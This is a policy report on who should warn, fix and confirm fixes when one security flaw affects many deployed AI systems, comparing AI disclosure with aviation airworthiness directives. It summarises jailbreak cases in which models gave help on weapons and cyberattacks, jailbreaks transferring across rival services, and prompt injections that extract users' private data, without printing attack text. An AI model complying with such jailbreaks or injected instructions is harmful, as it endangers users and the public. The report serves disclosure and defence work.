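# Who must warn and who must fix when a security flaw affects many AI systems in use

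## What has to happen when one flaw affects many AI systems in use?

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a large file of numbers that a company has trained on text and other data. Most businesses don't train their own but rent or download a model that somebody else made and build it into a product, so thousands of organisations can use the same model to answer customers, write code and sort email. If it has a flaw (a weakness in the model, its safeguards or the software around it that can lead to harm), all of those organisations may have the flaw too. Somebody then has to judge how serious it is, warn the organisations, supply a fix and check that the fix is in place. Aviation and ordinary software have had arrangements for this for decades, but those for AI are new and patchy.

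A case from May 2026 shows the difficulty. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the non-profit FAR.AI, tried to jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but with the jailbreak it complied every time, on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Somebody had already posted the jailbreak on social media for the previous version of the model, and it worked unchanged on the new one.

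DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights") and run copies outside the developer's control. Suppose a few thousand businesses use it in three common ways. Some send requests to DeepSeek's own online interface, some use a cloud company that runs the model on its servers, and some run downloaded copies on their own machines.

Software security already has names for most of the parties. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of flaws to software makers since 1988. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the finder, who discovers the flaw; the reporter, often the same person, who notifies the maker; the vendor, who makes the product; the deployer, who must install the fix; and the coordinator, who helps the others respond together. In AI, the vendor's role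 is often split between a developer, which trains the model and releases it or offers access to it, and a host, which is a cloud company or model repository through which others obtain or run it. A deployer is any organisation that runs an AI system in its own product or work, and a regulator is a public authority that can demand reports or order action. One organisation may hold several roles. DeepSeek, for example, develops its models and also runs a chat service on them.

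### Why one flaw reaches so many instances

An instance is one running copy or one deployment of a model, with its own settings, tools and data. The most obvious reason instances share flaws is that they share weights. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, gives Anthropic's Claude as an example. People use several versions and modes of Claude through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. *FLARE-AI* reports that developers say they need to know the model, version, access route and location to fix a flaw. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

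A developer can change every instance of its model while it alone runs the model, but not after it publishes the weights. Some models go from the first situation to the second within days. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government bodies that test AI models.

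Instances can also share safeguards. Anthropic runs its model Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A technique that gets past a classifier for one customer will probably work for every other customer behind the same classifier. Sharing also makes the repair easier, because one change to the classifier protects them all.

Jailbreaks can also transfer between models that share neither weights nor safeguards. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines a jailbreak made for one model as transferring to another if it also produces harmful behaviour there, as judged by a fixed test such as a classifier or a human reader. The paper's example worked on a model with 70 billion parameters and on one from a different family with 125 million. CERT/CC's public notice *Various GPT services are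 vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost identical wording on rival services. CERT/CC listed eight companies' services for one technique, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and seven for the other.

Attacks that work on one AI model often work on others, but this is far from automatic. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports the results of running 1,500 attacks, built from more than sixty publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of blocked requests, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. It found 448 on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are only indirect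 evidence about transfer, because they show how many jailbreaks the same search found on each model, not whether a particular jailbreak worked on several. A model on which the search found none may also still be vulnerable. Five days later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had drawn help with cyberattacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) Someone who has broken one model therefore cannot know which others have the same weakness until somebody tests them.

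### Jailbreaks, injections and ordinary bugs

In a jailbreak, the person giving the instructions wants the forbidden result. The amount of harm depends on the system as well as the model. Kumari writes in *Explained*, a November 2026 Business Standard article, that a basic chatbot may only produce harmful text, while a model with access to company databases and software tools can do more.

An injection works against the user. The attacker puts hostile instructions into data that the system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as if they came from the user. The security company Tenable found such flaws in ChatGPT that could have let an attacker extract private information from users' saved memories and chat histories. In some cases, the victim only had to ask a simple question. CAISI, the American body, measures this weakness separately as "agent hijacking". When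 it tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2, none of the public hijacking attacks succeeded, but the model withstood fewer rounds of tailored attacks than the closed American models did.

An ordinary bug is a flaw in the software around the model, such as a login fault that lets one customer open another's account. It can occur even when the model works correctly. Software companies have long experience with these bugs and usually have a team that handles them.

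The label on a flaw can decide whether anyone accepts the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes but accept reports about problems such as stolen data and login flaws. DeepSeek made a similar distinction in its 2025 reply to CERT/CC, calling the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. The categories also overlap. For example, one of Tenable's findings was a way around a safety feature that OpenAI had built to protect users from injections.

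### Six tasks, and what happens when nobody owns them

Whatever the kind of flaw, somebody has to:

1. receive the report;
2. judge its urgency;
3. tell those affected;
4. supply a mitigation, which is any step that reduces the harm, from a new filter to switching the system off;
5. apply the mitigation;
6. confirm that it is in place.

For ordinary software, someone is responsible for nearly all of these tasks. In the table of duties in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, vendors and coordinators receive reports, check them and rank them. The vendor prepares the patch, often under an embargo, a period in which the parties agree to keep the flaw from the public. Then one or more of the parties publish an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, lists the affected products and explains what deployers should do. Deployers then install the fix. Even for ordinary software,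 though, confirmation is only partly covered, because the reporter confirms that the fix works but nobody in the table has to check that deployers have installed it.

With AI, problems begin at the first task. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, at the email address that the company's bounty programme gives for model problems. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that finders of weapons-related ones first had to be admitted to a programme and sign a secrecy agreement. Both men have an interest in better treatment for outside testers, but the account of the SpaceXAI report is specific enough to count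 as some evidence.

By default, it is mostly the developer who judges how urgent a flaw is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to give flaws low ratings, because they like to advertise models that withstand outside testing. Governments can disagree, as when the United States shut down access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak days after its launch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has since released a common scale for cyber jailbreaks and is taking comments on it until 21 December 2026. Kumari lists the scale's four factors: what capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad or powerful that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to discover. None of them measures how many systems the jailbreak works on. CERT/CC did consider this in 2025, when it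 described two jailbreaks as low severity on their own but said their systemic nature raised the risk.

The hardest part of handling a shared flaw is telling everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so a finder whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to write to all five. A finder who has signed one company's secrecy agreement may not be free to do so. A coordinator helps, but companies can still get different amounts of notice. CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April, which gave OpenAI 50 days' notice and X 17. Deployers hear later still. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than twenty experts from industry, government and elsewhere, notes that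 few norms or channels govern how leading developers share security knowledge with the businesses downstream of them. When one organisation discovers a failure, others often do not learn of it until it happens to them.

Whether developers can supply a mitigation quickly is disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, while Google has maintained that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". When a model has been downloaded, one organisation supplies the fix and another has to apply it. If DeepSeek published a more secure version, every copy already on someone else's machine would stay as it is until its deployer replaced it. The deployer needs to hear about the new version and to have someone with the authority to interrupt a working product. Gekker and colleagues treat clear authority to take disruptive steps as a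 condition of any effective response.

The 2025 CERT/CC notice shows how little an outsider can learn about whether vendors have fixed a flaw. CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but its company-by-company record contains only one statement, from DeepSeek. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X are listed as "Unknown", with a note that CERT/CC had received no statement. Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is on the list of affected services. The companies may well have fixed the problem within days, but a business that had built a product on one of their models could not have learned that from the notice.

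### Reporting to an authority is not the same as warning deployers

Much of the public discussion calls all of these tasks "reporting". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguished three activities in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
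| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many directions | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

The Forum's warnings against broad reporting duties deserve some caution because its members are the companies that would have to file the reports. The distinction itself is sound, and it reveals two gaps.

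An incident report formally notifies a public authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred. Depending on how the rules define an incident, a jailbreak that nobody has yet used for harm may not trigger a report. The Forum would leave the sharing of such early signs voluntary. Its members have agreed to share jailbreaks with one another, but that agreement does not cover the thousands of businesses that use their models.

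The other gap is that incident reports go from companies to authorities, not to the businesses using the affected systems. The Forum also cautions that having a way to receive reports does not mean having the capacity to act on them. Even if DeepSeek had reported its jailbreak to a regulator within an hour, a business running a downloaded copy would not have known about it until somebody published an advisory or contacted the business directly. For downloaded copies, there may be no list of whom to contact.

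## What can each party do to an AI system already in use?

The obvious way to divide the six tasks is to give each one to a party that can perform it, since a company can't repair a model it has no access to or warn customers it can't identify. A party's ability to act depends on whether it can change the system, whether it knows of the flaw, and whether it can contact those affected. A party often meets one of these conditions but not the others, and which ones it meets depends largely on how the deployer obtained the model.

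### What a developer can change

The term "deployment corrections", for steps that a developer takes to limit a model already in use, comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They had in mind developers that control access to their models, and sorted the options into five groups:

- restricting users, by blocking particular accounts or by cutting off everyone except an approved list;
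- limiting how often people can use the model, by capping the number of requests, users or applications;
- limiting features, for example by filtering answers, stopping customers from retraining the model or trying to train a dangerous ability out of it;
- limiting uses, by banning high-stakes applications or taking away tools such as web browsing;
- shutting the model down, if necessary until an independent reviewer approves its return.

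A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's examples, a developer finds evidence that somebody is using its model to design a dangerous pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it fixes the problem.

Which option helps depends on the flaw. If one customer is abusing the model, closing that account may be enough. But once somebody has posted a jailbreak on social media, anyone can try it, and blocking accounts one at a time is too slow. A filter on the model's answers is more useful then because it can stop a forbidden answer no matter who asked. Anthropic did something similar when it added a new classifier for Claude Fable 5.

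O'Brien and colleagues call this kind of filter containment, which limits the damage, as opposed to remediation, which fixes the cause. Remediation may mean changing the model itself, then testing that the repair works and hasn't caused new problems. They also note that training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. That may be one reason jailbreaks keep turning up in models that refuse direct requests.

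Going back to an earlier version is quicker than building a new one, but it only works if the earlier version doesn't have the flaw. The jailbreak that FAR.AI used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was already circulating for the previous version, so a rollback would not have stopped it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer also withdraw older versions when it isn't clear that they are safe.

Somebody must also have the authority to act. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a model starts to misbehave between one and two in the morning. By five, the security team believes someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the company's emergency plan and shuts the model down without further permission. Some steps can be automatic, but false alarms are harmful, so the paper recommends a low threshold for mild measures such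 as filtering and a high one for a shutdown.

A developer that runs its own model is fairly well placed to learn about security flaws. It can monitor requests and answers, and outsiders who find a flaw would naturally report it to the developer, if it accepts reports. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a 2024 follow-up from the same group, treats continuous logging and monitoring as necessary support for any deployment correction.

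The model's developer can also contact its direct customers, but usually not the people those customers serve. In its services agreement, OpenAI (2025) makes each customer responsible for what end users do through the customer's application. If a software company builds a writing assistant on an OpenAI model, OpenAI has a contract with that company, which has the list of the assistant's users.

### Agreeing on the measures before an emergency

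O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree with customers beforehand on what happens when a model is restricted or withdrawn. The contract should contain a "deployment correction clause" that protects the developer when it takes either step. Customers in safety-critical work should have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Any guarantee of availability should make an exception for emergencies, so that the developer isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. The developer should also know in advance whom to call first. O'Brien and colleagues would start with safety-critical customers, in which they include makers of mental health apps. For individual subscribers, an email and a public announcement might be enough.

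Contract terms from the past two years let Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their systems in some cases. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic suspend some or all of a business customer's access if it reasonably believes that there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". A serious shared flaw could meet that test even if the customer had done nothing wrong. OpenAI's terms of use of March 2026, also on ConductAtlas, allow suspension if someone's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's usage policy of May 2026 also lets the company "throttle" (slow down) access, but that clause applies to users who have broken the policy, so it wouldn't cover an innocent customer with a flawed model.

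These clauses let the developer act quickly, which is only half of the advice. They don't give the customer a replacement for a suspended model, so a customer that needs one has to negotiate for it or build it. The customer also has to check which document takes precedence. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the customer's agreement wherever the two conflict, so a promise in the agreement may be weaker than it looks.

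### What a sudden withdrawal costs

In April 2026 a company with more than 60 Claude accounts suddenly lost access to all of them and had to appeal through an online form, Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. When access came back, the only apparent explanation was a false alarm, probably from an automated system. Although no shared flaw was involved, a business cut off because of one would face similar problems. Its staff couldn't do the work they had given to the model, its own product might stop working, and it might not know how long the outage would last.

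Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because its output included fabrications. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone depended on either by then. They fear that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on. Customers may leave for a competitor, and in some industries people could die if service is interrupted.

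According to ConductAtlas's summary, Anthropic's terms exclude liability for a customer's business losses from a suspension, including lost profits and data. This gives the developer less reason to hesitate in an emergency, but also less reason to avoid false alarms, and it leaves the deployer with most of the cost. O'Brien and colleagues suggest refunds or credits, perhaps more generous for some groups of customers than for others, but they also want developers to make sure that these costs never delay a necessary correction. It's hard to compensate customers without giving developers a reason to delay, and agreeing on the amounts beforehand is probably the best that a contract can do.

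Large customers can sometimes get better terms. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 to end Cursor's access to its models, it proposed a cut-off date in November. According to *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, a custom contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. A dangerous flaw would rarely leave time for eleven weeks' notice, but the case shows that contracts between developers and large deployers already cover when access may end.

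### What hosts and deployers can do

A cloud host that runs a model on its own servers can block requests at its interface, put a filter in front of the model, suspend the model for some or all customers or, as a last resort, cut the power. O'Brien and colleagues think companies supplying the computing power may have "unique leverage" over some parts of monitoring and shutdown. A host also knows which customers use which model because it bills them.

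The host may not know that there is a flaw, because a finder is more likely to write to the developer. The developer, in turn, may know little about what is happening on the host's servers. In its terms for customers who use Claude through Google Cloud, Anthropic (2024) states that it has no access to the customer's part of the cloud, including the prompts and outputs there. This is good for the customer's privacy, but it means Anthropic couldn't use those records to see whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. The developer and the host each hold information that the other needs. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to keep a record of who uses a model and by what route, whether any other company has a full copy, and where the model runs.

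A model repository has less control than a cloud host, because the models run elsewhere. It can take down the file or put a warning on the page. Either step may protect people who download the model later, but neither changes copies people already have.

The deployer decides what the model may do in its product. It can remove tools and permissions, so that an assistant can read email but not send it. It can also add its own filters, switch to another model or stop the system. To remove a permission, the deployer only needs to know what the flaw can lead to, not how it works. Switching models takes more preparation because the deployer has to test its product again, and the new model may have the same flaw, as the rival services in CERT/CC's 2025 notice did.

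Deployers usually know the least about a flaw before it causes trouble, but they may be the first to see the trouble. An employee may notice that an AI assistant has sent a customer list to a stranger. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to report promptly if they believe someone has compromised or attacked their account, but that clause doesn't cover a model that misbehaves while the account is secure. This reporting gap could widen as businesses give models more to do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human oversight, worsen existing information gaps between developers, system builders and deployers.

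### One flaw in four deployments

Suppose that a developer sells access to its model and also publishes the weights. A researcher reports that a hostile email can make the model send private records to an outsider. Four businesses use the model to answer customers' email:

- An insurer uses the latest version on the developer's own service.
- A travel agency uses the same service but has pinned an old version. It has chosen to stay on that exact version so that its product doesn't change unexpectedly.
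- A bank has retrained the model on its own letters and runs this customised version on a cloud host.
- A clinic runs a copy that it downloaded a year ago.

The developer has a filter ready on the day of the report and a repaired model a month later.

The insurer has the least to do. The filter protects it on the first day, and it receives the repaired model as the new latest version without installing anything. It may want to test its product again.

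The travel agency gets the filter only if the developer puts it in front of old versions as well as the latest one. It won't get the repaired model until it switches to a newer version. The developer can warn the agency and set a deadline for switching, or withdraw the old version and risk breaking the agency's product. The agency sensibly pinned the version to avoid surprises, but it now has to decide whether to switch, which the insurer never had to do.

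The filter on the developer's servers doesn't protect the bank, because the bank's email never passes through them. The developer has to give the filter to the host, and the host has to install it. The developer's repaired model doesn't fix the bank's version either, because the bank made that version by retraining the old model. The bank has to repeat the retraining on the repaired model and test the result. In the meantime, it can require an employee to approve every email before it goes out.

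The clinic could do all of this itself without anyone's permission. But the developer may not know that the clinic has a copy, so the clinic may never hear of the flaw.

| Deployment | What the developer can do | What a host can do | What the deployer can do | Who can contact the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer: latest version on the developer's service | Filter, repair or withdraw the model | No separate host | Remove permissions, switch or stop | Developer |
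| Travel agency: pinned old version on the developer's service | Filter or withdraw the old version, offer the repaired one | No separate host | Move to the repaired version, remove permissions, switch or stop | Developer |
| Bank: customised version on a cloud host | Supply a filter and a repaired model | Install the filter or suspend the model | Repeat the retraining, remove permissions, switch or stop | Host, and the developer if it has the bank's details |
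| Clinic: downloaded copy | Publish a warning, a filter and a repaired model | Repository can put a warning on the download page | Replace the copy, add the filter, remove permissions, switch or stop | Perhaps nobody |

Giving duties to whoever can perform them works well for the insurer, because the developer passes all three tests. For the bank, it works only if the parties split the work and the developer is required to tell the host what it knows. For the clinic, it gives nearly all the duties to the party least likely to have heard of the flaw, so it helps little unless someone else is required to make the warning easy to find.

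### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it, alter it, rename it and pass it on. The copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" for such models.

A warning can still help only if the person running the copy wants the flaw fixed. The clinic doesn't want to lose its patients' records, so it would install a repaired version if it knew of one. Someone using a jailbreak to get help with a weapon wants the flaw to stay, so they will keep the old copy. Warnings and repairs can therefore protect willing deployers from injections, ordinary bugs and customers who try to jailbreak their products, but they can't stop people from misusing their own copies. The developer's best chance to prevent that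 misuse is before it publishes the weights. Moonshot's plan for Kimi K3 left at most eleven days for this.

Several duties remain possible after publication. The developer can issue an advisory that names the affected versions, release a repaired model, and supply a filter that also works with the old one. It can invite downloaders to join a mailing list for security notices. A repository can show the warning on the model's page and, if people had to log in to download the model, write to them. Cloud hosts that run the open model for customers can replace their own copies. Deployers can keep a record of which model and version they use, without which they won't know whether an advisory applies to them. (AI laws impose some duties of their own.)

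One objection to letting duties depend entirely on capacity is that a developer could then escape the duty to repair by publishing its model's weights. The developer chose to publish them knowing that it couldn't take them back, which is a good reason to expect warnings and repaired versions from it, even though it can't install those versions itself. But publication also benefits deployers. Nobody can switch off the clinic's copy overnight, and the clinic can add its own protections without waiting for the developer.

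### Do developers or deployers bear primary responsibility for security?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how responsible seven kinds of party were for addressing 24 risks from AI. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The researchers counted capability as only one part of responsibility, along with obligation (how far a party should take the lead) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm).

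For nearly all the risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. They also gave high ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and comparatively low ones to companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data. Those who put developers first argued that developers choose the design and default settings, and that preventing harm at the source is more effective than having many others react to it later.

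Security flaws in AI systems were one of the 24 risks. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, and 103 of them listed this one. An anonymous participant rejected what they called the consensus view that developers are primarily responsible for it. They argued that the vulnerability is in the whole AI system and not in the model, so whoever deploys the system has to secure it. They added that even the makers of ordinary software are difficult to hold responsible for its flaws. Another participant considered deployers the most responsible for privacy, because they choose the suppliers, decide what data the system receives and how long to keep it, and deal directly with the users.

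The majority and the dissenter on security disagree less than it seems, because the dissenter also counted a developer that offers its model as a service as a deployer. Both views therefore give the developer a large share of the responsibility in the cases of the insurer and the travel agency. They differ on the bank and the clinic. The dissenter has a point about permissions and monitoring there, since the developer controls neither. But a clinic can hardly be expected to produce a repaired model, so the majority's case for making the developer responsible for that task is stronger.

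The study can't establish who should do which task. Saeri and colleagues asked about responsibility as a whole and acknowledge that they didn't separate who could act from who should. A single rating also covered two different tasks, preventing a flaw before release and warning people about it afterwards. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company, so few ratings came from the developers who were rated most responsible. Saeri and colleagues think the disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data wouldn't resolve.

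They also warn that sharing responsibility among many parties can leave none of them responsible. The bank faces this danger more than the other three businesses because its developer, its host and its own staff can each do part of the work, and each may assume that one of the others has already done it.

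## How does aviation divide the duties?

Aviation law reduces that danger by assigning most of the six tasks to named parties before an aircraft carries any passengers. A regulator examines the design and formally approves it by issuing a type certificate to the company responsible for it, usually the manufacturer. That company then has duties towards every aircraft of the type, including those it sold decades ago. A national register lists each aircraft with its owner's name, and only licensed mechanics or approved organisations may sign for repairs.

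### From a fault to a signed record

Airlines often notice a fault first, and they have to report it. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) gives an airline 96 hours to send the faults it recorded in each 24-hour period to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator. The UK CAA's *M.A.202 Occurrence reporting* requires whoever is responsible for an aircraft to report a dangerous condition to both the regulator and the organisation that designed the aircraft. If one of them ignores the report, the other still has it. Someone who reports a jailbreak to an AI developer and gets only an automated reply has no such backup.

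The manufacturer must then report serious defects to its own regulator. The American deadline is 24 hours after the manufacturer "has determined" that a reportable defect has occurred, according to the rule text used for training by ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair shops. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows 72 hours after a company identifies a possible unsafe condition. According to EASA's guidance in *21.A.1 Scope*, a company that finds an immediate and particularly significant hazard should tell the regulator what it knows at once, then send a full written report within the 72 hours. It should send its first findings and planned measures within 30 days and, in principle, a complete analysis within three months.

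Both deadlines run from when the manufacturer recognises the fault, not from when it occurs, so a manufacturer that needs a month to understand a fault can report it after that month and still be on time. This is reasonable for a company that is investigating, because it can't report a defect it hasn't recognised. But the same rule would do little about an AI developer that never opened the finder's email. European aviation law partly deals with this problem by requiring manufacturers to run a system for collecting and investigating reports, and to tell known operators how to use it.

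Once the manufacturer has a remedy, it sends instructions to operators in a service bulletin, or in an alert if the matter is urgent. A bulletin is normally only advice. To make the work compulsory, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA's guide *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes an internal review board that decides whether a condition is unsafe enough to need a directive. EASA reviews the manufacturer's data and proposed remedy, and may ask for changes before issuing a directive.

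A directive may require the work before the next flight, by a certain date or after a certain number of flying hours. According to EASA's *What are Airworthiness Directives?*, a longer deadline means a lower risk of an accident in the near future. The operator must then comply, and in the United States anyone who flies an aircraft that doesn't meet an applicable directive is breaking federal rules. An operator that can't use the standard remedy may ask the regulator to approve another way of reaching the same level of safety. The bank in the previous section would need a similar option, because its retrained model couldn't take the developer's repair.

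Finally, somebody has to prove that the work was done. The mechanic who does it signs the maintenance record. American owners must keep a list of the directives that apply to each aircraft and how they complied with each one, and they must give the list to the buyer if they sell the aircraft. An inspector or buyer can therefore check years later whether the work was done on a particular aircraft.

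### How a warning crosses borders

The country that registers an aircraft (the "state of registry") often isn't the one that oversees its design (the "state of design"). Under Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the state of registry informs the state of design when it first registers an aircraft of a given type. The state of design must then send safety information about that type to every country that has informed it. If the information includes mandatory measures, the state of registry either adopts them directly or assesses them and takes suitable action of its own. It must also report what it learns about faults to the state of design.

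This exchange lets a manufacturer deal mainly with one regulator. When the FAA introduced the American reporting duty in 1970, it left out foreign manufacturers because it could already get the information from the authorities in their own countries. The rule still exempts them. Airbus reports to EASA, EASA notifies the FAA, and the FAA orders American airlines to act.

No comparable treaty requires a government to tell others about a flaw in an AI model from its country. If a Chinese regulator learned of a serious flaw in DeepSeek's model, it would have no duty like the one in Annex 8 to warn the countries where businesses use the model, and it would not have a list of those countries.

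### Emergency directives

The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive, invites comments and then issues a final rule, which may differ from the proposal. Some defects need a faster response. If the work has to be finished in less than 60 days, the agency can adopt a rule immediately and take comments afterwards, according to the FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. It issues an emergency airworthiness directive when owners or operators must act at once. EASA normally issues its own emergency directives when the deadline is under 30 days, and doesn't consult anyone first. An emergency directive can apply to just a few aircraft. One in June 2026 covered 16 Airbus A380s with wing parts that needed inspection, as Aviation Week's *Airbus A380 Wing Spars Should be Inspected Urgently, EASA Says* (2026) reported.

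American law lets an agency skip public comment if it has "good cause", such as when the delay would be impracticable or against the public interest. The agency must explain its reasons in writing, and the public can still comment later.

The FAA sends an emergency directive directly to all known owners and operators of the affected aircraft, by fax, letter or other means. At first the directive binds only those who actually receive it, a limit that the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* calls "actual notice". In American law, an agency's rule ordinarily binds the public once it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Until then, the FAA can't hold owners to an order they have had no chance to read. The FAA normally publishes an identical rule there within 30 days, which then applies to everyone.

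The method depends on having addresses. A clinic that downloaded its model without leaving a name wouldn't receive such an order, so it wouldn't have to obey until the order was published. Even then, its staff might never read the order.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly dropped. The drop lasted about four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigators. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of height and there were 22 minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed safely.

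JetBlue identified a faulty flight-control computer in its defect report to the FAA, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. The computer, called an ELAC, helps control the angle of the nose. The trade publication AirlineGeeks reported the same information on 5 November in *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). But the fault could have been limited to that one aircraft. Investigators sent the computers to their manufacturer in France to be examined, and Airbus studied how the wider flight-control system behaved.

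On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. It sent airlines an alert requesting immediate action. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. They could act so quickly partly because each reused existing work. EASA's directive referred operators to Airbus's instructions, and the FAA's required them to follow EASA's directive, with a few changes for American rules. Airlines in different countries therefore had the same repair to make.

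The regulators acted before anyone had proved the cause. Airbus had identified the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor, and the American investigation was still going on. French investigators had put the event in the lowest of their three categories, but the regulators worried that the next one could be much worse. The FAA explained in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that the fault could move the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, strongly enough to overstress the aircraft. The aircraft could then lose the ability to fly and land safely. A regulator that waited for serious harm before calling a flaw urgent would have waited too long here, and the same question of whether to wait arises with a jailbreak that nobody has yet exploited.

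Roughly 6,000 of the 11,300 A320-family jets in service might have had the problem. About 3,000 A320-family jets were in the air when Airbus sent its alert, according to CTV News' *Europe’s Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*. The fix for most of the 6,000 was to return to an earlier version of the software, which a technician copied to the computer by cable from a device called a data loader, brought into the cockpit. This took two to three hours per jet, according to Kelly, Ganapavaram and Hepher (2025) in *Global airlines race to fix jets as Airbus apologizes following A320 recall*. Some older aircraft needed a different computer because theirs couldn't load the software this way. Airbus first estimated that there were about 1,000 of these, then lowered the number.

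EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) required the repair only on A320-family aircraft that had the affected computer version in certain configurations, and barred airlines from converting other aircraft to those configurations. It allowed an airline up to three flights without passengers to get a jet to a place where it could be repaired. The FAA calculated that its order covered 2,007 American aircraft, of which only about 550 might need work. It estimated three hours of labour, or $255, per aircraft, but had no figure for parts. The estimate doesn't include cancelled flights, which cost some airlines far more. Avianca, a Colombian airline with around 100 affected jets, stopped selling tickets for travel dates up to 8 December.

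By 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work. This is impressive for a repair that someone had to do by hand on each jet. CERT/CC couldn't make a similar count of the systems still to be fixed for the two jailbreaks it published in 2025.

The recall also exposed weaknesses. *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025), a Reuters report in the Oman Observer, cites industry sources who said that Airbus didn't know in real time which software version each aircraft had, because airlines' reports reached it late. A national register can therefore show a regulator who owns an aircraft without showing which software is on it. The alert didn't list the affected jets' serial numbers, so airlines spent about a day working out which of their aircraft it covered. At least one large airline also ran short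 of data loaders.

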